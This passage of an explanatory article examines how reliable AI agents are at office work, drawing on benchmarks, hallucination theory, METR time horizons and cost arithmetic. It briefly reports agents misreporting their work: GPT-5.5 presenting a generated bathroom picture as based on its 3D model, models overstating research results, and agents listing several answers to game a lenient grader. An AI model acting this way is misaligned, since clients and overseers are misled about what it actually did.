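| Find the four numbers whose sum is closest to a target | n³ | 10,926 |
| Pack the most valuable items under a weight limit W | n · W | 12,421 |

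The subset problem is the one the clerk faces with the lump payment. It has the fastest worst-case growth in the table, yet the models wrote fewer tokens for it than for sorting. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model can often find a suitable subset by trying likely candidates, whereas a sorted list is a long answer in which early mistakes carry forward. The two problems about four numbers have the same worst-case growth, but the second took more than five times as many tokens. The model can stop work on the first as soon as it finds four numbers that fit, but no four numbers in the second hit the target exactly, so it has to check that no other four come closer.

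These results don't contradict complexity theory, which describes only how the work grows as a problem gets larger. Wu and colleagues averaged over program-generated lists of up to 100 items, which they didn't choose to be as hard as possible. Their tests therefore resemble ordinary work more than the worst case does, and a company choosing tasks for an agent needs to know how it performs on ordinary work.

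Wu and colleagues propose a measure of their own. They let a model write 16,000 tokens of reasoning, cut the text off after 1,000 tokens, 2,000 tokens and so on, and asked for an answer from each shortened version. If Aᵢ is the share of correct answers with a budget of bᵢ tokens, the difficulty of the task is

1 − [ Σ ½ (Aᵢ + Aᵢ₊₁) · (log bᵢ₊₁ − log bᵢ) ] / (log 16,000 − log 1,000).

The sum is the area under the curve of accuracy against the logarithm of the token budget. A task that the model always solves within 1,000 tokens scores 0, and one that it never solves scores 1. A task that it always fails with 3,000 tokens and always solves with 4,000 scores about 0.45.

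The five models largely agreed on which tasks were difficult by this measure, with an average correlation of 0.834 between their rankings. A plain count of tokens did just as well, at 0.836, though it depended more on how the researchers worded the prompt. On average, the measure correlated much more strongly with the length of the correct answer (0.60) than with worst-case time (0.28). The researchers also used it to order a small model's training examples from easy to hard. Accuracy on two kinds of problem left out of training rose from 46.3% to 48.3%, but results varied by more than that between training runs.

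In one set of tests closer to office work, the models had to apply written rules on airline baggage fees, basketball transfers and taxes, at three levels of difficulty each. Their rankings of the nine tasks agreed at 0.94. But on 200 mathematics problems, the measure had almost no relation to difficulty labels based on guidelines for human contestants. So a manager can't safely assume that the tasks junior staff find hard will also be the hard ones for an agent.

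### How agents score on office tasks

Computational limits are therefore unlikely to make agents fail at most office work, but agents do fail at it. Three benchmarks, or sets of tests, show roughly how often.

OpenAI's GDPval covers the widest range of occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes examples such as writing a quote for medical equipment and reporting on an insurance claim. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's. In the first round, without knowing which was which, they rated Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good in 47.6% of tasks, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, Brand and Burnham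 report.

APEX-Agents covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. *Introducing APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and Nitski, 2026) describes workplace information as typically “messy, incomplete, and spread across documents and chat threads”, and Mercor, which sells expert-written data to AI developers, designed APEX-Agents around this problem. Teams of professionals spent five to ten days acting out a project, producing emails, spreadsheets and slides that averaged 166 files per project. An agent then gets a task and access to the files. One of the shorter tasks is to calculate a company's price-earnings ratio, which takes a single division, so nearly all the work is finding the right two numbers.

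An agent passes a task in APEX-Agents only if it meets every requirement on a list. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of the time. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 had the best score, 68.6%, on the revised version described in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026).

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that freelancers completed, most of them for paying clients. The projects include animations, floor plans, music and data visualisations. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had three people compare each AI agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A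 Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

| Benchmark | Average time for a professional | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | 47.6% (September 2025) | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | 24.0% (January 2026) | 68.6% (September 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

Some newer figures are higher but hard to compare with these. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 88.3% on 213 of the GDPval tasks, but Mercor ran that test itself, and its percentage may not measure the same thing as OpenAI's. The same page gives Gemini 4 Carbon 84.2% on APEX-Agents. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, that ranking now uses the average share of requirements an agent meets, a measure that gives credit for unfinished work. The best score in January by that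 measure was 39.5%.

The improvement isn't all due to better models. Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* has 240 tasks, half as many as the original. Mercor's experts reworked them so that the files and messages always contain enough information to settle on one answer, and Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that the clearer tasks raised scores overall. The conditions for the Remote Labor Index also became more generous. At first agents had an hour per project, according to Brand and Burnham, and a budget of $30, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5.

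### What goes wrong

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults their judges described in about 400 evaluations. The work was of poor quality in 45.6% of cases, incomplete in 35.7%, spoiled by corrupt or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistent in 14.8%, with some results in more than one group. One video lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. Some drawings looked like a child's, and a house looked different from one view to the next.

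Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on only about 4% of projects even when the developers installed more software and allowed much more than an hour. An hour is short for a project that took a freelancer several days, but lack of time doesn't seem to be the main reason agents left work incomplete. Researchers have found that agents do worse on coding tasks that take people longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such pattern in these projects. Agents could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

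Some agents also failed to detect that their work was bad, or passed it off as something else. One client wanted a floor plan and a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model of the room, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't based on the 3D model. The Center for AI Safety's researchers got better results when a second agent criticised each piece of work and sent it back for revision, because the agents doing the work rated it too highly. This takes more computation, which helped because it was used to check the work.

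An AI judge made the same kind of mistake about the finished projects. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%, even though the researchers had adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. A judge has to open the 3D file and look at the room to discover that the bathroom picture was a fake, and the AI judge couldn't reliably operate the software.

Repeated attempts at the same task give more direct evidence against a shortage of computation as the cause of failure. In the first APEX-Agents tests, each agent tried every task eight times. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 23.0% of attempts, but it succeeded at least once on 40.0% of tasks. Unless the extra successes were lucky guesses, it could do those tasks, and something other than their complexity determined whether a given attempt succeeded.

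Bennett and colleagues identified one likely cause. The instructions told agents that relevant details might be in emails, chats and other files, but Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched the messages in only about 15% of their attempts. In some tasks, a model found the right figure in messy correspondence on one attempt and didn't look for it on another. Kimi K3's success rate on a given task was 29.7% higher when it searched, the largest improvement of any model. The attempts with a search may also have been more careful in other ways, so searching may not explain the whole improvement.

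When details were missing, other agents gave several answers, which Mercor calls scattergunning. The original grading program only checked whether the right answer appeared somewhere in the response, so hedging raised an agent's score. The revised version gives no credit for it. A banker who doesn't know whether a client prefers a calculation with the mean or the median normally finds out and picks one, and the files in the revised tasks always contain the information needed to choose.

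Working longer didn't guarantee success either. Vidgen and colleagues stopped any attempt after 250 steps because agents that got that far were usually stuck in a loop. Kimi K2 Thinking averaged 92 steps and 1.6 million tokens per task but passed only 4.0% of the time. On GDPval, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, counted 24 turns per task for GPT-6 Astra and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. In Mercor's separate tests on GDPval, the two models scored almost the same, at 86.7% and 86.6%.

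Mercor's page also lists tests for particular kinds of office work. The best scores were 71.5% on accounting tasks, 59.8% on customer support for a bank with 700 interconnected policy documents, 49.5% on negotiating changes to contracts, and 27.4% on producing memos and marked-up drafts to a lawyer's standard. The tests have different scoring rules, so the exact order means little. Still, legal drafting involves almost no calculation, so a shortage of computation can't account for such a low score.

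### Work without a complete brief

Even these tests leave out much of what makes office work complex in the everyday sense. Brand and Burnham point out that in all three main benchmarks the agent gets one set of instructions, works alone and hands in the result. It can't ask the client what they meant or show a colleague a first draft, and it doesn't have to know the company's wider policies. They expect agents that score highly to change how people work, with more time spent delegating and checking, but don't think high scores would show that agents can replace whole jobs.

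Programming shows the difference between completing a clear task and producing acceptable work. In Mercor's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 98.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix reported faults in existing software. It scored 54.6% on FrontierCode, where the people who maintain a program set the standard. They consider whether the code is correct, changes only what it should, and follows the project's conventions. The FrontierCode problems may be harder, but a contributor who doesn't know a project's conventions would also do worse on that test.

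Google DeepMind's account of its own work suggests that people still direct much of it. In October 2026, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). This suggests that people are no longer needed mainly to write the code. The 88% figure covers everything from a brief instruction to a substantial rewrite, so it isn't AI's failure rate.

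Research is harder to specify in advance than most office work, and two tests in 2026 asked agents to do it with little guidance. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after experiments costing thousands of dollars. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method. A larger budget might have helped, but a limited budget wouldn't explain why the first two models misjudged their results.

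In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose human answers had not yet been published. The agents completed all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions reviewed the results and rejected both. Two questions are too few to give a failure rate.

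## Impossible tasks and unreliable ones

Vishal Sikka told Wired that there is "no way they can be reliable", which is a claim about how often agents fail. The dead-end argument needs such a claim as its fourth premise, because a business can tolerate an agent that rarely fails. But the Sikka paper contains no failure rates. It argues that some tasks are impossible for a language model, and those tasks may rarely come up.

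The coverage ran three claims together:

- Some tasks are impossible for agents.
- Agents will always make some errors.
- Agents make errors too often to be useful.

A calculator can't display every digit of π, but shopkeepers still rely on calculators. Offices employed typists for a century even though every typist makes some mistakes. A program that approved expense claims by tossing a coin would be useless, even if every claim were easy to judge.

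The Sikkas' argument doesn't show how often agents fail. One of their examples is a prompt that tells a model to do any task it likes, provided the task takes X operations, where X is more than the model will perform. A model may well be unable to comply, but people have no reason to write such a prompt at work. To show that agents are unreliable, the Sikkas would have to estimate how often real work includes tasks above the models' computational ceiling, and how often agents then give wrong answers. Their theorem gives no error rate even for those tasks, since they count a correct guess as a hallucination.

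### Whether errors can reach zero

Theorists have studied whether language models must make some errors, mostly without using computational complexity. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, considered statements such as “Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday”. People post many sentences like this, so a model trained to imitate text will produce some too. It has no information about what strangers had for lunch, so nearly all the sentences it makes up will be false.

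The theorem gives a minimum rate for such errors. Leaving out terms that are tiny for large amounts of training text, it is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration.

The share of facts seen only once indicates how many facts the model never saw, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once, for example, has probably missed many others. If half the lunch posts in the training text appear only once, a model that imitates them faithfully will make up about half of the lunch posts it writes.

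Miscalibration is the gap between how often the model produces each kind of statement and how often that kind occurs in real text. The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each document contains at most one such fact, that nobody could work out the facts from other facts, and that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the rest.

Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, because developers train models further after pretraining, which reduces hallucination and makes the models less calibrated. They also see no statistical reason for a model to make errors in arithmetic, because it can learn the rules. Their theorem therefore does not support the Sikkas, whose worked examples are calculations.

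Both went on to co-author the OpenAI paper that Futurism mentioned, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). The paper extends the result to models that answer questions and can reply “I don't know”. It argues that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have gone through just the first stage of training. A system that combined a calculator with a database of answers and replied “I don't know” to everything else would never hallucinate, though it would be of limited use.

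"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the persistence of hallucinations partly to tests. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, nine give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a guess can only help a model's score. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With t at 90%, the test deducts nine points for a wrong answer. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering, while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point.

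OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, compares two models on a test of factual questions. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of them, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong, about a third as many errors as the older model. OpenAI expects that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find, but a model can decline to answer those.

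This also weakens the Sikkas' claim that a model must hallucinate when a task is beyond it. Kalai and colleagues agree that computational complexity limits every AI, and they list hard computation as one of several sources of error. In their example, a model is asked to decrypt a coded message, and they count "I don't know" as a valid answer. An agent can decline an impossible task, although current agents often try anyway.

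The Sikkas cite a stronger result, *Hallucination is Inevitable* by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024). It uses the same kind of argument as the time-hierarchy theorem to prove that any language model gives wrong answers to infinitely many inputs, however its developers train it. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept this but prove that the probability of meeting one of those inputs can be made as small as anyone likes. For example, a model could fail on every prompt longer than a billion words, which is infinitely many prompts, without anyone ever typing one.

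The proof by Suzuki and colleagues requires enough good training data and some knowledge of how long users' inputs tend to be. The amount of data is the difficulty, because the proof assumes nothing about how the answer to one question relates to the answer to another. The training data would therefore have to cover nearly every question that users are likely to ask. The proof shows that a very low error rate is mathematically possible, but not that any developer can get enough data to achieve it.

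*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies error rates in an idealised game between an algorithm and an opponent. The opponent secretly picks a language, which here means an infinite set of strings, from a collection the algorithm knows. The opponent then reveals one string at a time, and after each one the algorithm must produce another string from the same language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had already shown that some algorithm eventually stops making errors if the languages in the collection can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Panigrahi and colleagues proved that for collections too large to number, the lowest possible error rate can be any figure up to 100%.

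The game assumes that every example is correct and that play goes on forever. Computer programs can be numbered, so a collection is of the easier kind if each of its languages has a program that defines it. The unavoidable error rates arise only in collections that include languages no program can define, so they are a poor guide to office software. Even in the easier case, the theorem doesn't limit the number of errors before the last one.

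### How errors compound

An agent that rarely makes errors can still fail most long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability p, and one step's success doesn't affect another's, then all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, an agent completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. A check that catches and repairs nine errors in ten cuts the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1%, which raises the agent's success rate on that task to 90%.

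According to Jacobs in *Software engineer on the real state of AI agents*, the engineer Utkarsh Kanwat used this arithmetic in 2025 to argue against long autonomous workflows. At a 95% success rate per step, which Kanwat considered optimistic, a 20-step workflow succeeds only 36% of the time. He called this “mathematical reality” and denied that it was a problem of model capability. But the success rate per step is itself a measure of capability, and at 99.9% the same workflow succeeds 98% of the time. Kanwat's own agents avoid the problem by working in three to five steps. Each step can be checked separately and undone, and a person confirms it before the agent continues.

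The formula works fairly well for simple, uniform steps. It predicts that GPT-6 Astra would get about 45 of the 100 unchecked chains of arithmetic right, and the model got 51.

Estimating how many tasks an agent will complete from its accuracy per step can be badly wrong when errors come in clusters. Suppose an agent gets 99% of all its steps right. If the errors are spread at random, it completes 37% of its 100-step tasks. If it instead misunderstands one task in a hundred, gets every step of that task wrong and makes no other errors, it completes 99% of them. Clustering can also defeat a check by a second agent, if that agent shares the misunderstanding.

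Steps can also become harder when they are part of a longer task. Ruiqi Zhao tested this in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), using two open reasoning models and a task in which a program could check every step. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on the same opening steps when the task had twice as many steps. The largest part of the drop came from the longer lists of data in the prompt. A company that tests an agent on short tasks and multiplies the success rates may therefore overestimate its success on long ones.

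### The half-life model

The best-known measurements of agents on longer tasks come from METR, a non-profit research organisation that tests AI systems. It pays skilled people to do software tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to agents. For each agent, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% chance. Neither figure measures how long the agent works, which is usually much less.

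In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a simple rule could explain the gap. If an agent has the same risk of failing in each minute of human work, its chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the 50% horizon. Physicists use the same formula for radioactive decay, so Ord called h the agent's half-life. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

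The formula puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, or 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The measured figure was 15 minutes, which is close given how noisy the data were. The 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, or 51 seconds. Ord thought the pattern might arise because a long task consists of many subtasks, because failing any one of them can ruin the result, and because agents were poor at recovering from their mistakes.

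In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, to the same kind of data:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k).

Here λ sets the scale and k the shape. If k is 1, this is the half-life model. If k is less than 1, the success rate falls quickly on short tasks and more slowly on long ones. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and mostly around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. Ord concluded from these results, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the risk of failure probably isn't constant.

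### Time horizons in 2026

Horizons have grown a lot since Ord's first analysis. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and had to guess how long people would take on many of them. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

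In November METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as both improving fast and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress was less impressive where a program couldn't check the result. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

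The table shows what a 50% horizon of 12 hours would imply at higher success rates. The first column of estimates uses the half-life model, and the second uses the Weibull curve with k = 0.6.

| Success rate required | Longest task, half-life model | Longest task, Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |
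| 99.9% | 1 minute | Under 1 second |

The bottom rows can't be taken literally, because hardly any office task takes a person less than a second. But they show that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to the horizon at the success rates many businesses want. Ord found that the Weibull curve and the curve METR uses fitted the data about equally well, but the Weibull curve gave a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If 1% of the tasks were impossible because of a mistake in the instructions, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 99% of them.

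The 50% and 80% figures also depend on choices in the analysis. METR's *impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that the 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The time the horizons take to double changed much less, by under 10% in every version of the analysis.

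The time a task takes people isn't an even measure of its difficulty for AI either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

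For an office manager, the choice of tasks probably matters more than any of these corrections. METR's main measurements cover self-contained software tasks with clear criteria for success. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores fell substantially when people, rather than automatic tests, judged the work as a whole. METR likens its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, since an employee who already knows the project would usually be faster.

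### Consistency from one run to the next

An agent with 50% average accuracy might have an even chance on every task, or it might always succeed on half the tasks and always fail on the rest. A company would much prefer the second kind, because it could find out which tasks the agent can do and give it only those. Running an agent again after it fails helps only if its failures vary from run to run.

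METR has models try each task six times, so its data can help distinguish impossible tasks from unreliable ones. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR. If each run had been a coin toss, GPT-5 would have succeeded all six times on fewer than 2% of the tasks.

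Other agents in METR's data show the same pattern. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's runs on a given task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. GPT-5.2's results on APEX-Agents also fit the pattern. If it had a 23% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded at least once in eight tries on 88% of them, but it did so on only 40%.

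Merlet Echavarría, whose 2026 results Zhao also cites, measured a stricter horizon, the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. On average, it was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. The half-life model, with independent runs, predicts that it would be four times shorter. So agents are more consistent than that model implies, but a company that needs an agent to get the same task right every time still has to choose much shorter tasks than the ordinary horizon suggests.

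Consistency also bears on Ord's inference from Hamilton's curves that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and half have one of 10 hours. At a length of 1 hour, the average success rate is 72%. If every task had the same constant risk, the success rate would fall to 7% at 8 hours. Instead it falls only to 29%, because the agent still completes most of the easier tasks. The risk seems to fall with time, although it is constant within each task.

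Zhao proves that curves like Hamilton's can't distinguish a falling risk from a mixture of this kind. Repeated runs can distinguish them under certain assumptions, and under those assumptions the four-in-a-row results suggest that the risk rises during a task, with k at about 1.6. One assumption is that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task, but Zhao's own experiments include a case where a similar assumption was false. Nobody yet knows whether an agent halfway through a long job is more or less likely to fail in the next hour than it was at the start.

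### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used error correction to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Reasoning models had begun to fail at seven or eight disks when they wrote out the whole solution. MAKER asked for only one move in each call to a model. It repeated the request until one answer was a set number of votes ahead of every other, and it discarded any response that showed signs of trouble.

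The arithmetic of voting explains why this works. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, the votes are independent, and all the wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. If the system waits until one answer is k votes ahead, it picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p at 99% and no voting, the chance of completing all the moves is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁷⁷. Requiring a lead of three votes raises it to 34%, and requiring a lead of four raises it to 99%. A lead of four takes slightly more than four votes per move on average, or about 4.3 million calls in all. That is expensive for a puzzle, but voting makes a practically impossible task reliable without a better model.

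*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) gives a similar explanation, in which splitting up the task stops errors from accumulating and voting cross-checks each step. Its theory doesn't cover agents that debate each other, because their messages can be persuasive but wrong.

The Tower of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. A known rule determines each move, and the model can apply it knowing only the positions of the disks and the previous move. Each step has one right answer, so a program can count identical votes. The model's errors are also rare and mostly random. Voting increases errors on steps that a model usually gets wrong, such as the few moves in Checkers Jumping that o4-mini finds hard. If 40% of votes are right and the rest agree on one wrong answer, voting until one answer leads by four gives the right answer only 16% of the time.

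Some office work resembles the Tower of Hanoi. An agent that copies totals from 10,000 invoices can read each one separately, and a program can compare several readings of the same total. A market report is much less suited to this method. Two good analysts would write different paragraphs, so a program can't count matching answers, and a poor choice of topic in the introduction affects everything after it.

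### Filing papers and running a reactor

Vishal Sikka is probably right that people should forget about agents running nuclear power plants, because a plant can't tolerate many wrong decisions. Computational complexity isn't the reason, since deciding to close a valve may take hardly any computation.

Suppose an agent files 1,000 documents a day and puts 1% of them in the wrong folder. That leaves ten misplaced documents a day, most of which somebody can find with a search. An agent taking 1,000 actions a day in a control room with the same error rate would take ten wrong actions a day. Even at one error in a million, it would take a wrong action about every three years, and some of those can't be undone.

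It is also much harder to show that an agent meets the stricter standard. An office that checks 300 documents and finds no mistakes can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, because an agent with a 1% error rate would get through 300 without a mistake only about 5% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million error-free actions. The test would also have to include rare emergencies, which records of ordinary days don't contain. A filing agent can leave an unclear document for a person to check in the morning, but an emergency in a control room may not allow time for that.

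Pumps fail and operators make mistakes even in a power plant, so engineers add separate safeguards that work when one part doesn't. An agent will always make some errors, but that alone doesn't rule out using one there. Its errors would have to be very rare, and other safeguards would have to catch them. A filing office can accept far more errors, and how many depends mainly on what a misplaced document costs.

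## When an imperfect agent is worth using

A company can put a price on an agent's errors and compare the total with what it pays a person. Suppose an agent does a task, and then a person or a program checks the result. When the check catches an error, a person does the task instead. When the check misses one, the company bears the loss. The expected cost per task is

a + c + (1 − p)[qH + (1 − q)L].

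The company always pays a, the cost of running the agent, and c, the cost of the check. The agent succeeds with probability p, so it makes an error with probability 1 − p. The check catches a share q of those errors, and each caught error then costs H, the cost of having a person do the task. Each error the check misses costs L.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A person costs $40 per task, running the agent costs $2, and checking its work costs $6. The agent succeeds 85% of the time, and the check catches 90% of its errors.

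If an uncaught error costs $500, the average error costs 0.9 × $40 + 0.1 × $500, or $86. The agent makes an error on 15% of tasks, which adds an average of $12.90 per task to the $8 for the run and the check. The agent is worth using in this case because the total, $20.90, is about half the cost of having a person do the task.

If an uncaught error costs $5,000, the average error costs $536 and the total rises to $88.40. The company should then keep the person, even though the agent is as accurate as before. The two options cost the same when an uncaught error costs about $1,773.

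If an uncaught error costs $5,000, the agent would become worth using if its success rate rose to about 94%, or if the check caught about 96.5% of errors. A company can often improve its check without waiting for a better model. If an uncaught error costs less than about $84, this check costs more than it saves, so the company may not need it.

The Sikkas' theorem could matter here by lowering p, or q if another language model does the checking. If one task in a hundred were impossible for the agent, p would fall by at most one percentage point, which would add at most 86 cents to the cost of each task when L is $500. The company would hardly notice unless impossible tasks were common or errors on them were unusually expensive.

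The formula leaves out the errors that people make. If a person makes an uncaught error on 2% of tasks, and each error costs $5,000, the person costs $140 per task. The agent costs $101.90, including the cost of errors people make when they redo its work. A company that compared the agent with an employee who never makes errors would therefore have chosen the person, who costs more.

Checks also raise false alarms. If this check wrongly rejects 10% of the agent's correct results and a person redoes them, the cost rises by $3.40 per task. There is also the cost of setting up the agent. If a company spent $100,000 on setup and saved $19.10 per task, as in the $500 case, it would need about 5,200 tasks to recover the money. An expected cost is an average, so this formula isn't enough for a company that a single error could bankrupt.

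### Adoption and returns

Researchers could test whether agents are worth their cost by randomly assigning similar tasks to agents and to people, then adding up all the costs, including losses that appear months later. Many widely quoted figures from 2026 come from surveys instead, and the managers who answer them may not know how much an agent's errors have cost.

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0% of US business establishments were using AI in the latest Census Bureau survey, and that 28.2% expected to use it within six months. Adoption was 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier, and it was above 60% in computing and publishing. But the survey covers AI in any business function, so a café that writes its menus with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that runs thousands of agents.

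Much of this use is still small in scale. In September, the research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) reported on a survey of 1,303 people at organisations with revenue of at least $50 million. Only 22% of the organisations had successfully spread AI across several business units or put it at the centre of how they work. About 11% of respondents didn't know what their own department had spent on AI in 2025, so they couldn't have worked out even *a*, the easiest cost to measure. Still, 85% of department heads planned to spend more in 2026. They may have seen good results or feared falling behind competitors.

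Another survey is more directly about replacing staff. In the third quarter of 2025, Gartner (2026) questioned 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion that were testing or using agents or other automation. About 80% of the companies had cut staff. Those with higher returns had done so at nearly the same rate as those with small or negative returns, so the cuts don't seem to explain the difference. Gartner concluded that companies do better by investing in people who can guide the systems. The survey can't establish that, because companies that invest in their staff may be better run in other ways. Gartner also sells advice on the subject, and the survey took place when the best agents failed most of the office tasks researchers gave them.

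Managers often blame their own organisation's skills and data when agents fail. In an April report on IT operations departments, Gartner (2026) found that managers most often saw AI fail at repairing faults automatically and at managing workflows within and between systems. Of the managers who had setbacks, 38% said that a lack of skills was still holding them back. The same share of managers named poor or missing data as a direct cause of failure. An agent working from an out-of-date list of servers will restart the wrong one, however much computation it can do.

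### Token bills

AI developers usually charge businesses by the token, so a company's bill grows with the length of each task as well as the number of tasks. *‘You just hired a million bad employees’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a firm whose spending on Anthropic's models was $20,000 in December and about to pass $1 million in July. The firm told analysts at the bank UBS that it didn't want its staff to stop using the models, but it had set up alerts for heavy users and planned to keep administrative staff off the most expensive models. UBS estimated in June 2026 that token costs were a real concern for about 60% of organisations, and by July it thought the share was higher.

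A firm's bill for agents can grow fifty-fold because it gave them fifty times as many tasks at the same cost per run, so the increase alone doesn't show that the firm is losing money. But if the tasks are the same as before, each run has become fifty times as expensive. In the worked example, that would raise a from $2 to $100, far more than the $40 a person costs. With L at $500, the agent is no longer worth using once a run costs more than $21.10.

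George Sivulka, who runs the AI company Hebbia, blamed the way people use agents. He estimated that only one employee in a hundred knows how to give an AI the background it needs, and said that agents with poor instructions run over and over, trying to correct themselves. If he is right, bad instructions both raise a and lower p. He offered no data for the estimate, and Hebbia sells AI software to large companies, so he has a reason to blame customers' management more than the technology.

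Several firms told UBS that they had begun to send routine work to cheaper models and keep the best ones for the most important work. The formula shows when this makes sense. If a cheaper model cuts the cost of a run from $2 to 20 cents and L is $500, the company saves money as long as the cheaper model's success rate is no more than two percentage points lower. If L is $5,000, the success rate can be no more than a third of a percentage point lower.

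### Law firms

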